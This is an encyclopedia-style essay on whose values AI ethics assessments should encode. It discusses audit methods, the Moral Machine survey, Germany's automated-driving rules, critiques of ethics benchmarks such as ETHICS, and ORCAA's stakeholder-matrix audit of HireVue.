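# Whose Values Should AI Ethics Assessments Encode? Stakeholder-Relative and Universal Standards

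## What an AI ethics assessment does and what "whose values" means

An AI ethics assessment is a structured judgement of whether an AI system is ethically acceptable in the setting where people use it. Governments, companies, researchers and journalists assess software that ranks job applicants, decides loan requests, predicts which hospital patients will get worse or picks out welfare claims for investigation. Some assessors work with the maker's help and see its documents, while others test the system from outside, knowing only what any customer knows.

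Every such judgement needs a standard, meaning the values, rights or rules the assessor judges the system against. Auditors of company accounts take theirs from accounting rules, but AI assessors have a wider choice. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 75 organisations that had already published ethical guidelines for AI. Assessors can also use human rights treaties, national laws, opinion surveys or the wishes of the people the system acts on. Two assessors who agree on every fact about a system may therefore still disagree on the verdict.

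### Audits, impact assessments and benchmarks

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* distinguishes two kinds of audit. A bias audit tests one suspicion about a system already in use. Outsiders usually do it without seeing the code, by comparing the system's inputs with its outputs. In *Gender Shades*, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and found that the services misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women most often. In a regulatory inspection, a regulator or professional auditor checks whether the whole system, and ideally the organisation around it, follows a set of rules. This requires either the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

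In an impact assessment, the assessor works out how a system will affect people or has already affected them. The system's makers or buyers normally write the assessment before launch. Canada's government sorts systems into four levels, based on how reversible and lasting their effects are, how vulnerable the affected people are, and what recourse those people have. Duties increase with the level, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists peer review, publication and a human in the loop among the duties at the top level.

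A benchmark is a fixed test that yields a score, so anyone can compare systems, though some researchers deny that any benchmark could capture how ethical a system is. *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects and their Impact* (2026) describes two trial audits in which the method gave meaningful results only after it was tailored to the particular use, even for projects with similar aims. Results become harder to compare as assessors tailor the method more.

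Mökander and colleagues at Oxford, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, defined ethics-based auditing as a structured process for checking whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. The auditor must be independent of the people who run the entity, and the principles concern what those people ought to do beyond obeying the law. The definition allows any coherent and justifiable set of principles, including one an organisation writes for itself.

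That openness was deliberate, because Mökander and colleagues thought it naive to expect anyone to settle the disputes of moral philosophy before putting a system to use. They are surely right, but the openness limits what a good result can establish. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to check whether its use of AI in drug development matched its own published principles, as Mökander recounts in *Auditing of AI* (2023). A customer could learn from a clean result in this kind of audit that the company follows its principles, but not whether those principles are good.

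### Who commissions an assessment and who relies on it

Mökander lists regulators who want to know whether a system is legal, companies that want to reduce their own risks, and outsiders deciding whether to deal with a company. All are stakeholders, meaning anyone who affects or is affected by the system, including its maker and buyer. The affected people are the narrower group of job applicants, claimants or patients on whom the system acts.

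The people an AI system affects seldom commission its ethics assessment and often never see it. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 auditors from 23 organisations in seven countries. Most said clients came to them because of regulation, and the next most common motive was reputation. The auditors dealt mainly with data scientists, risk managers and executives, and far less with the public or vulnerable groups. They wrote their reports almost entirely for readers inside the client company. The interviews date from 2022 and cover private-sector work, so they include little about journalists and campaign groups, who routinely publish their findings.

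Public bodies can be just as reluctant to publish audits, however. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe how their organisation, Eticas, audited a Latin American government's system for predicting which children are at risk. The system scores 3.9 million children on 280 variables. Eticas found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody has released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard could find fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

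Whoever pays for an assessment also tends to influence its standard. The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed let the client decide which trade-off between performance and fairness was good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors of the leading AI companies define the metrics and criteria themselves. The auditors would then have to make that choice instead of the company.

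### Where values enter

Suppose a company sells software for supervising exams that students sit at home. A webcam films the student and the room. The software matches the student's face to an identity photograph and flags the student for looking away for a long time or if a second person appears. A member of staff reviews each flag, and a flagged student waits two extra weeks for a mark. Universities in two countries, A and B, use the same version with the same settings. In both countries, it catches three-quarters of the students who cheat, but wrongly flags 4 in every 100 honest students with lighter skin and 8 in every 100 with darker skin.

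In Country A, every student lives near an exam hall, and most say in a survey that they object to cameras in their homes. In Country B, many students live a day's travel from the nearest hall and would drop out without remote exams. A scandal over paid impersonators has made employers there distrust degrees, and most students welcome the cameras.

An assessor has to decide which harms to look for before measuring anything. One who looks only for bias will find the gap between 4 and 8 but miss the younger brother who shares the bedroom and is filmed. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers, and about 90% of them concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest covered seven other principles, including dignity and autonomy. An assessor who relies on existing measures will therefore mostly assess those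 first four.

An assessor must also choose a metric. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) considers a bank that uses an algorithm to grant loans. The bank could aim to approve two groups, such as men and women, at the same rate, or it could aim for equal false positive rates, where a false positive is a loan to someone who turns out unable to repay. Mathematicians have proved that in virtually all cases no system can satisfy all the common fairness measures at once, so the bank must choose. In simulations, equal approval rates sometimes left the poorer group worse off, because the bank lent to people who then defaulted. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend starting from the purpose that the concept of fairness serves in that setting, picking a specific conception of fairness, and deriving the metric from it. If one follows the philosopher John Rawls and cares most about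 the worst-off, the metric should track the error that harms that group most, which for loans is false positives. This procedure is sensible, but it also shows that the choice of metric rests on a theory of justice, which another assessor may reject.

The assessor also needs a threshold for the chosen metric. Rismani and colleagues found an explicit criterion for only 213 of their 791 measures, or 26.9%. One common rule of thumb is that the disadvantaged group should get a favourable outcome at least 80% as often as the most advantaged group. The exam software can pass or fail this rule, with correct arithmetic either way, depending on what the assessor compares. If the favourable outcome is being left alone, honest students with darker skin get it 92% of the time and those with lighter skin 96% of the time. The ratio is about 0.96, so the software passes. If the assessor compares wrongful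 flags instead, the rates are 8% for darker-skinned students and 4% for lighter-skinned students. The second rate is half the first, so the software would fail the same 80% rule.

The last step is to weigh gains against losses. In a group of 1,000 students of whom 20 cheat, the software will catch 15 of the cheats and delay the marks of between 39 and 78 honest students, depending on the make-up of the class. No measurement can settle whether catching those 15 justifies the delays. Mökander and colleagues accept that an audit cannot settle such conflicts either, and *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) calls the choice between incompatible definitions of fairness "a fundamentally political question".

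Some practitioners prefer to avoid the word "ethics". In the Center for Data Innovation's *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI* (2022), Kazim explained that he and his colleagues at the audit firm had dropped the word because everyone has their own ethical worldview, and had switched to terms such as "responsible AI" and "auditing". The new terms may well reassure clients, but assessors still have to make the same four choices.

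### Five verdicts on the same facts

Suppose five assessors judge the exam software, each by a different standard. The first uses the maker's published principles, which require that the software catch most cheats and that a person review every flag. The second asks what most students think. The third weighs the interests of everyone involved, from students to employers. The fourth applies a charter of rights, which forbids filming people at home if a less intrusive method would work and forbids any system from burdening one racial group more than another. The fifth applies national law. Suppose also that Country A's parliament has approved remote supervision and Country B's has banned companies from storing images of faces.

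| Standard | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's principles | acceptable | acceptable |
| Students' opinions | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Interests of everyone involved | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Charter of rights | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| National law | acceptable | unacceptable |

Assessors who go by people's opinions and assessors who go by their interests agree here, but they could disagree. Students in Country B might welcome the cameras only because nobody has told them about the error rates. They would then favour software that might not serve their interests.

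### What "relative" can mean

People who see a table like this often say that ethics is relative. They could mean any of three things, only one of which is a controversial claim about morality.

A single standard can give different verdicts in different settings. The charter's rule on filming at home prohibits the software in Country A, where students could use an exam hall instead, but permits it in Country B, where many students live too far from an exam hall and have no milder alternative. (The software still fails in Country B, but because of its unequal error rates.) Similarly, the philosopher David Wong (1998) notes in *Descriptive relativism* that some moral differences between societies may come from applying the same values under different conditions. He adds the relativist's reply that this cannot explain some disputes, such as the one over eating animals.

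"Relative" can also mean that people's interests or wishes are inputs to the judgement. The assessor who weighs interests has to find out what students in each country need and want, and the answer will vary, but the principle that everyone's interests count stays the same. This assessor's standard is stakeholder-relative, meaning that it is drawn from the values or interests of the people involved with a particular system. It does not imply that moral truth varies from place to place.

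Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture, group or person. On this view, "it is wrong to film students at home" could be true by the standards of Country A and false by those of Country B, with no further fact about which country is right. Philosophers call this metaethical relativism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* distinguishes it from the descriptive claim that societies disagree deeply about morals. A survey that finds such disagreement does not by itself show that both sides are right. Relativism is also different from tolerance, the view that one ought not to judge or interfere with other people's practices. Tolerance is itself a moral claim and needs its own defence.

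Critics object that relativism leaves no basis for condemning a slave society whose norms approve of slavery. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, relativists typically answer that people can criticize such a society without a non-relative foundation.

One therefore cannot infer an assessor's philosophy from their method. Someone who surveys students may believe that majority opinion makes the software right or wrong, may only want evidence of harms that an outsider would miss, or may think it disrespectful to decide for people without asking them. The assessor would be a relativist only if they believed that a group's opinion determines what is right for that group alone.

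### What "universal" can mean

"Universal" is just as ambiguous. A universal standard is meant to apply to every system and person, whatever the people involved value. The word describes the standard's scope. The charter's ban on unequal burdens covers both countries, and would do so even if a single lawyer had written it.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that a value can be universal even if not everyone accepts it, as long as people anywhere may have reason to see it as valuable. If Sen is right, students in Country B who don't mind the error rates have not shown that the ban is wrong. Likewise, a principle that every government has signed might still be a poor one.

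Finally, a standard may be universal in the sense that it is true whatever anyone thinks. Moral realism is the belief that some moral claims are true in this way. A realist who holds that it is wrong to burden students because of their skin colour will say that it would still be wrong if every student and minister in both countries approved. Realism and relativism are not the only options, since some philosophers hold that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false.

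One can defend universal standards without being a realist. The human rights scholar Jack Donnelly defends the universality of human rights on the grounds that they serve a function, that international law recognises them, and that people with different moral outlooks can converge on them. He rejects as indefensible what he calls ontological universality, which is close to the realist's claim, and he leaves considerable room for national and cultural differences. A relativist may also hold every company to a human rights treaty because their own society demands it. Conversely, a realist who is unsure what the moral truth is may consult stakeholders at every step.

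## Surveyed opinion as the standard: the Moral Machine and Germany's driving rules

An assessor who judges a system by people's opinions first has to collect them. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began doing this on an unusual scale with the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill if it could not save everyone. Three months later, a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister began to write rules for the same kind of accident. It reasoned largely from constitutional law and forbade choosing victims by age, although visitors to the website strongly favoured sparing the young.

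### What the Moral Machine measured

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills someone. Participants click on the outcome they prefer. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. Staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy inside the car.

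A session has 13 dilemmas. The software makes one entirely at random and draws the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six factors: species (humans or pets), the number of characters, and the characters' age, gender, fitness and social status. In every dilemma, it also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

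Because the software shuffles these factors independently, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one on its own. Their measure is the probability that respondents spare characters with some feature, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age they found:

P(spared | young) − P(spared | old) = 0.49

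When a younger group faces an older one and exactly one group survives, their probabilities of being spared add up to 1. A gap of 0.49 then means that respondents spared the younger group about three times out of four, which is a strong preference but not a unanimous one.

Respondents also strongly preferred sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. They moderately preferred sparing people crossing legally over jaywalkers, and weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers.

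Participants in the Moral Machine were volunteers, and most of those who filled in an optional survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, and the direction and order of the effects stayed the same except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. That is reassuring, but this kind of reweighting cannot correct for whatever leads people to take part. The dilemmas are also much simpler than real accidents, because who everyone is and who will die is always certain.

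### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found that they fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

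The clusters differ mainly in the strength of each preference. Respondents in Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status, and those in Southern countries had a much stronger one. Southern respondents also cared more about sparing women and fit people, and less about sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally each varied little across the three clusters.

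In their accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues wrote that machine ethics would be truly universal only if all people in all countries shared the same preferences. Amartya Sen's sense of "universal" is much less demanding, and the clusters do not rule out a universal standard for cars in that sense. But they show that asking everyone and keeping only what they have in common could produce only a standard with very little content.

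Taking a country's opinions as the standard for its cars raises another difficulty. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest this may be because regular encounters with inequality influence people's moral preferences. If they are right, a car built to local opinion in a very unequal country would be more likely to run over a homeless person, partly because the country already treats homeless people badly.

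### What the German commission decided

Germany's commission had 14 members under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. They included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national motoring club and the federation of consumer organisations. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules.

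Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by any personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

| Choice | Moral Machine respondents | German rules |
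|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | strongly favour humans | humans come first |
| More or fewer lives | strongly favour more | programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable |
| Young or old | strongly favour the young | no distinction allowed |
| Women or men | favour women | no distinction allowed |
| Fit or unfit | favour the fit | no distinction allowed |
| Passengers or pedestrians | slightly favour pedestrians | those who create the risk may not sacrifice the uninvolved |

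The two prohibitions are based on human dignity. In 2006 the Constitutional Court overturned a power to shoot down hijacked airliners, on the grounds that the state would be using innocent passengers as mere instruments for saving others. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving conceded that this position was controversial, but said lawmakers should observe it.

The commission refuses to trade lives but allows cars to minimise injuries. It reconciles these positions by arguing that a programmer does not know who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, then it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

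Favouring the young fails that test, because it protects children by raising the risk to older people. People who are already seventy when the rule begins would bear the added risk without ever having had the protection, so it would not work to tell them that everyone is young once and gains from the rule over a whole life. The commission's own position is also incomplete, because it could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them. It recommended further study.

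Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow the public, and they do not conclude from their data that Germany was wrong. But they warn that officials who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. On this view, public opinion is evidence of how people will receive a standard, but it does not determine what the standard should be.

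Germany's parliament turned the ban into law four years later. According to the Library of Congress, in *Germany* (2021), the Autonomous Driving Act covers vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas. Each vehicle must have an accident avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and, if injury to human life is unavoidable, does not weigh people by characteristics such as age or sex. Neither requirement settles whether a car should steer towards one person to miss three. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), the last of whom had sat on the commission, find in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the act still handles unavoidable accidents poorly.

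An inspector can at least begin to apply the German rule by checking whether the software uses age when it chooses a path. A car that ignores age would pass that inspection but fail one based on the Moral Machine.

### Turning answers into votes

Some of the Moral Machine's creators wanted to use public opinion to make decisions, as well as describe it. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that chooses for the car. According to the MIT Media Lab's page about the project, philosophers have argued for centuries without producing ethical principles that a programmer could treat as ground truth, meaning the known correct answers used to check a system. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore proposed using society's preferences instead.

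As *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) describes the method, a computer learns a model of each person's preferences, summarises them all in a single model, and applies a voting rule to the options in a particular dilemma. In the simplest form, each person's model is a list of weights, β, with one weight for each feature, such as the age of the people spared. The summary is the average of all *n* lists:

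β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + βₙ) / n

The car describes each option *x* by the same features, multiplies each feature by its average weight, adds the results to get the score β̄ · x, and picks the option with the highest score.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines what happens when two groups disagree and people answer strategically. Suppose 100 people each give a weight between −1 and 1 to sparing the young. Sixty mildly favour the young, at 0.2, and forty strongly favour the old, at −0.6. If everyone is honest, the average is −0.12 and the car spares the older person, because the minority cares more. But if the sixty exaggerate and all answer 1, the average rises to 0.36. If the forty then all answer −1, the average only falls to 0.2, so the car still spares the younger person.

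The paper's general result is that whenever such voting settles into a stable pattern, the majority group wins every case. Other voting schemes remove the reason to exaggerate, such as letting one randomly chosen voter decide, but they have serious faults of their own. (Some designers of public consultations look instead for statements that opposed groups both accept.)

The worry about an overbearing majority is weaker for age, because older respondents to the Moral Machine also favoured the young on average, as did every other subgroup that Awad and colleagues examined. It matters more for a preference such as sparing executives over homeless people, since few homeless people are likely to have taken part.

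### The case against an ethics benchmark

If a car can learn from the survey, an assessor can also use the survey to grade cars. The philosopher Travis LaCroix and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni argue that no such test could measure how ethical a system is. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, take the Moral Machine as their case study: the dataset would be people's answers, and the metric would be how closely a car's choices match them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

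1. Survey data describe what people say they want a car to do. It does not follow that the car ought to do it.
2. A benchmark for ethics needs a ground truth, so it needs correct answers to moral questions.
3. If moral realism is false, there are no such answers, and the benchmark measures something else, such as average opinion.
4. If moral realism is true, the benchmark still fails, because the world contains endless rare situations that no dataset covers.
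5. Researchers should therefore stop asking whether a system is ethical and ask whether it matches certain values, stating which values and whose.

LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that dilemmas are a particularly bad source of correct answers because philosophers invented them for another purpose. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one case you can save them by switching it to a track where it kills one person, and in the other by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch but would not push, although the numbers are the same. Philosophers use the contrast to work out which differences matter morally, and the cases themselves don't establish which choice is right.

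LaCroix and Luccioni also worry that a company whose car scores well could advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's, and that customers would trust it for a quality nobody had measured.

### From "is" to "ought"

The first step of the argument is correct but limited. Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that facts cannot establish what ought to be done without a premise about what ought to be done. Collecting forty million decisions instead of forty does not remove the need for that premise.

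But a defender of the voting system might add the premise that cars ought to treat people as most of the public wants, because the public shares the roads and bears the risk. This is a recognisable democratic principle, and it makes the argument valid. The argument now depends entirely on that premise, however, which looks weak in this setting. Democracies do not normally let majorities decide whose life counts for less, and visitors to a website are not an electorate. The German rule also needs a premise, that the law must never treat a person as a mere instrument. The commission stated and defended that premise, whereas the survey results cannot justify the preference for executives.

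### Does an assessment need moral facts?

The claim that there are no correct answers without moral realism seems too quick. For a cultural relativist, a good survey of a group's norms would be decent evidence of what is right for that group. LaCroix and Luccioni mention such views and reply that people who try to benchmark ethics are not aiming at social conventions. That may be true, but it only concerns what researchers intend. A cultural relativist would instead object to the Moral Machine because a worldwide average combines societies that each need their own benchmark.

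A more important reply is that tests can have correct answers without any moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni consider a version of this reply, that a vision system can learn to pick out unicorns although there are none. They answer that pictures of unicorns exist and people agree on what a unicorn looks like, whereas there can be no accurate data on morality without moral facts. But then the correct answer depends on agreement, and people can create agreement by making a rule. Whether a car weighed its victims by age has a correct answer under German law because parliament enacted the rule. The inspector can apply that rule without a view on whether moral facts exist.

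LaCroix and Luccioni could accept all this, since they allow that one can benchmark conventions. They object to calling the result "ethical". On this reading, their conclusion is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. A good score, like a clean audit against a company's own principles, doesn't show that the standard itself is ethical.

Stating a standard is not enough, however. A manufacturer could announce that its cars always protect the passenger, and the cars could meet that standard while killing pedestrians. Laws are published too, but legislators also debate them, courts can strike them down, and voters can replace the people who made them. An assessment similarly needs reasons for its standard that people outside the company can examine.

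*Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence* (Peterson, 2024) offers an account of what such reasons might be. Clayton Peterson, a philosopher in Quebec, thinks that ethical choices need reasonable justification rather than moral truth. A justified choice appeals to values that no reasonable person would ignore. Two people can reasonably disagree about whether an infection-tracking app should put privacy or safety first, but it would be unreasonable to give either value no weight. Peterson agrees with LaCroix that opinion data cannot provide the justification, because what people think about a car's decision does not settle what they should think.

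Peterson also rejects relativism, arguing that people can criticise their own values and must stand outside them to do so. This argument is less convincing, because people can use some of their values to criticise others without ever stepping outside all of them at once. Peterson anticipates this reply and says that judging all of one's values this way would be circular, but a relativist may be content to examine a few at a time.

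The rest of his account does not depend on that argument, and it fits ethics assessments well. However, it does not settle whether age should count. People can defend sparing children because they have more life ahead of them, or defend the German ban because each person has equal dignity, and a reasonable person would recognise both values. Justification rules out some standards, such as ranking people by wealth, but somebody with the authority to decide must choose among the rest.

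### Rare situations

LaCroix and Luccioni's point about rare situations holds even for someone who is certain of the moral truth. A self-driving car may encounter a situation unlike any in its training or tests, and a mistake there can kill someone. They contrast this with a chess program, which at worst loses a game.

This is a serious limit, but it applies to every test of anything that acts in the world. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and never on black ice, so we supplement driving tests with insurance, police and accident investigations. The German commission similarly wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons of accidents involving automated cars. Rare situations don't make benchmarking impossible, but they are a good reason not to rely on a benchmark alone.

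### The ETHICS dataset

The same problems arise with language models. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built the ETHICS dataset to test whether these models understand morality, using short scenarios labelled by crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) call it probably the most-cited dataset of its kind. The two, who both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of three categories named after moral theories: utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) and virtue ethics.

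The utilitarianism prompts come in pairs, and the model must pick the more pleasant scenario. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the pairs. With a sample of 100, the rate for the whole category could plausibly be between about 12% and 28%. Even at the low end, the answers of a model with a perfect score would differ from those of these two philosophers on roughly one pair in eight.

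They attribute this to poor labels, and cite their professional training as a reason to prefer their own. That seems fair for questions about moral theory, but it is less clear that philosophers are experts on which of two afternoons is more pleasant. Some of the disagreement may arise because people enjoy different things, and better-qualified labellers would not remove it.

They also found faults that do not depend on whose labels are better. They judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts could not be answered correctly without more context. A model could get 18% of the deontology prompts right just by identifying what is physically impossible. The categories also fail to match the theories. Utilitarians need not think pleasantness is all that matters, and a utilitarian can follow rules as faithfully as a deontologist, for a different reason. So a model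 might score well on "deontology" even if it cannot recognize what makes a view deontological.

Judging a scenario well is also different from acting well. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin cite a review of more than 1,200 psychology papers, which found that researchers had been much better at studying how people think about morality than how they behave. A language model that labels scenarios well may act badly when someone gives it a task. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin suggest starting instead from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, which psychologists have checked across cultures. That would probably measure a model's moral outlook more reliably, but describing the outlook would still not show whether it is a good one.

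### What a test can do with disagreement

If a benchmark has one correct label for each question, everyone who disagrees with a label counts as mistaken. Its designers could drop the contested questions, but then the test would cover only easy cases, and an assessor most needs to know how a model behaves in hard ones. They could instead record how many people gave each answer and check whether the model can predict the split. That would be a useful test of the model's knowledge of public opinion.

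A third approach is to grade the model's reasons and accept more than one verdict. This fits Peterson's view that a dilemma has several justifiable answers and that an ethical choice is one a person can explain. A model asked about the swerving car could pass whether it spared the child or refused to consider age, as long as its answer covered what would be lost under each choice. It would fail if its answer never mentioned that someone would die. Someone still has to write the list of considerations a good answer must mention, and two examiners might write different lists. But people who disagree about a verdict can often agree on what is at stake, so the lists should overlap more than the verdicts do.

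### Does "values" answer the question?

LaCroix and Luccioni's remedy is to talk about values. They describe alignment as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, here the AI system. The agent may pursue a different objective or have information the principal lacks. An assessor then has to say who the principal is and ask how well the system serves the principal's values.

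This would make many claims more honest. Instead of calling its car ethical, a company could say that the car agrees with three-quarters of the choices made by visitors to an MIT website, most of them young men. LaCroix and Luccioni's new word is also better than "responsible AI", the auditors' replacement for "ethics", because it comes with a duty to disclose something.

It does not determine whose values ought to count in an assessment. That is a moral question, and replacing the word "ethics" with "values" does not answer it. LaCroix and Luccioni recognise this, and criticise AI researchers for neglecting the question of which values are appropriate. But they overstate how open the matter is when they say that even if utilitarianism were correct, one would still have to ask "utility for whom?" Classical utilitarians answer that everyone counts equally. One may reject that answer, but it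 shows that some ethical theories specify whose interests matter.

Self-driving cars show why the choice of principal cannot be left to the buyer. LaCroix and Luccioni note that customers might prefer a car that always protects them, even if the right thing to do were to swerve into a barrier and kill the passenger. Such a car would be well aligned with its owner's values. But the pedestrian it hits never delegated anything to it, so an assessor who wants to take the pedestrian into account needs a reason to include people who neither made nor bought the car.

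## Stakeholder interests as the standard: the HireVue audit and audit matrices

A self-driving car can hurt a pedestrian, so her interests count even though she didn't buy it. Some auditors base their method on this idea. They list everyone a system could help or harm, work out what each of them has at stake, and look for ways the system could fail them. They judge the system by people's interests, which can differ from people's opinions. For example, a job applicant has an interest in fair treatment even if she has never thought about hiring software.

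Companies usually keep audit reports confidential, but in 2021 HireVue, an American company whose software assesses job applicants, released one that used this method. Many people have a stake in HireVue's software. According to Fortune (2026), over 60% of the companies in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest in America, used its algorithms in May 2023, as did eight of the ten largest federal agencies.

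### The Ethical Matrix

HireVue's auditors used a grid called the Ethical Matrix. Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and the philosopher Hanna Gunn presented it in a 2020 book chapter. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, which O'Neil co-wrote, credits the original framework to the bioethicist Ben Mepham.

*Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023) explains that the auditor begins by defining a use case, meaning who uses the system, on whom, and to make what decision. The same software may need several audits. *Auditing as policy* (O'Neil, 2023) gives the example of a score that predicts diabetes. A doctor can use it to keep a patient well, while an employer can use it as a pretext for not hiring that patient.

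The auditor then asks people from each stakeholder group how the system could succeed or fail from their point of view. Each group gets a row and each concern gets a column. If members of a group have different concerns, O'Neil's *Algorithmic Stakeholders* gives them separate rows, such as one for older applicants and one for applicants with disabilities. For every cell, the auditor considers how much the concern matters to that group, how likely things are to go wrong, and how bad that would be. Finally, the auditor measures the concerns and decides which most urgently need a response.

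In a talk covered by DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix*, O'Neil coloured each cell green, amber or red for a positive, neutral or negative effect. An auditor of the exam software in Country A, where every student lives near an exam hall, might fill in the grid like this:

| Stakeholder | Wrongful flags | Filming at home | Catching cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with darker skin | red | red | green |
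| Students with lighter skin | amber | red | green |
| People who share the room | no concern | red | no concern |
| Employers | no concern | no concern | green |

In Country B, many students would drop out without remote exams, so the auditor might change the students' cells under "filming at home" to green. The cell for people who share the room would probably stay red, because the younger brother gains little from being filmed.

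Two people can fill in the grid differently for the same system. In her talk, O'Neil used the example of COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to be rearrested. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. O'Neil drew a matrix of ProPublica's argument, with a red cell at the intersection of black defendants and false positives. She then drew a second for the reply by COMPAS's maker, which defined fairness in other ways, including predictive parity (roughly, that a given score should mean the same risk whatever the defendant's race). Each matrix correctly records what one side cared about, but a judge deciding whether to use COMPAS would still need to know which concern should take priority.

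O'Neil accepts that the process is subjective and that a different choice of stakeholders would lead to different conversations. She presents the matrix as a way to make sure nobody has ignored an obvious problem. The matrix seems well suited to this modest aim.

### The HireVue audit

In April and May 2020, O'Neil's firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), audited one of HireVue's products for the company. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers ready-made assessments for students and other people early in their careers. Applicants answer interview questions on a webcam and play psychometric games, and algorithms use the results to score them on eight qualities, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability. ORCAA and HireVue chose a use case in which the employer interviews the highest-ranked applicants, rejects the lowest-ranked, and has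 a person review the rest.

ORCAA interviewed several teams inside HireVue, including data scientists and psychologists, as well as one of HireVue's clients and a researcher on AI fairness. To learn about applicants' concerns, it spoke to Integrate Advisors, representing neuro-atypical candidates, and to Jopwell and re:work, representing minority candidates.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It used stakeholders' concerns to decide what to examine, but its conclusion relies partly on a legal test. HireVue compares groups' pass rates using American regulators' 80% rule of thumb. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is about 0.93, which is above 0.8, so the assessment passes. HireVue does not release an assessment if the gap is large by this measure and unlikely to be due to chance.

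ORCAA also found that the software accurately predicts the scores that trained reviewers would have given applicants, or that applicants would have achieved in psychometric tests. Software that accurately predicts reviewers' scores can still reproduce their prejudices. Comparing pass rates between groups would reveal some of those prejudices, but HireVue often had no data on applicants' religion or disabilities.

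The interviews also raised concerns that a comparison of pass rates would miss. Applicants with speech disorders might find it disconcerting to record themselves, and less tech-savvy applicants might struggle with the games. Some applicants did not understand what the assessment was measuring. Others might refuse to take it. If those who refuse are mostly from one group, the hiring process could be unfair even if the software treats the remaining applicants equally. HireVue searched its records, found suggestive evidence that some groups abandoned the assessment more often, and planned a survey of job-seekers.

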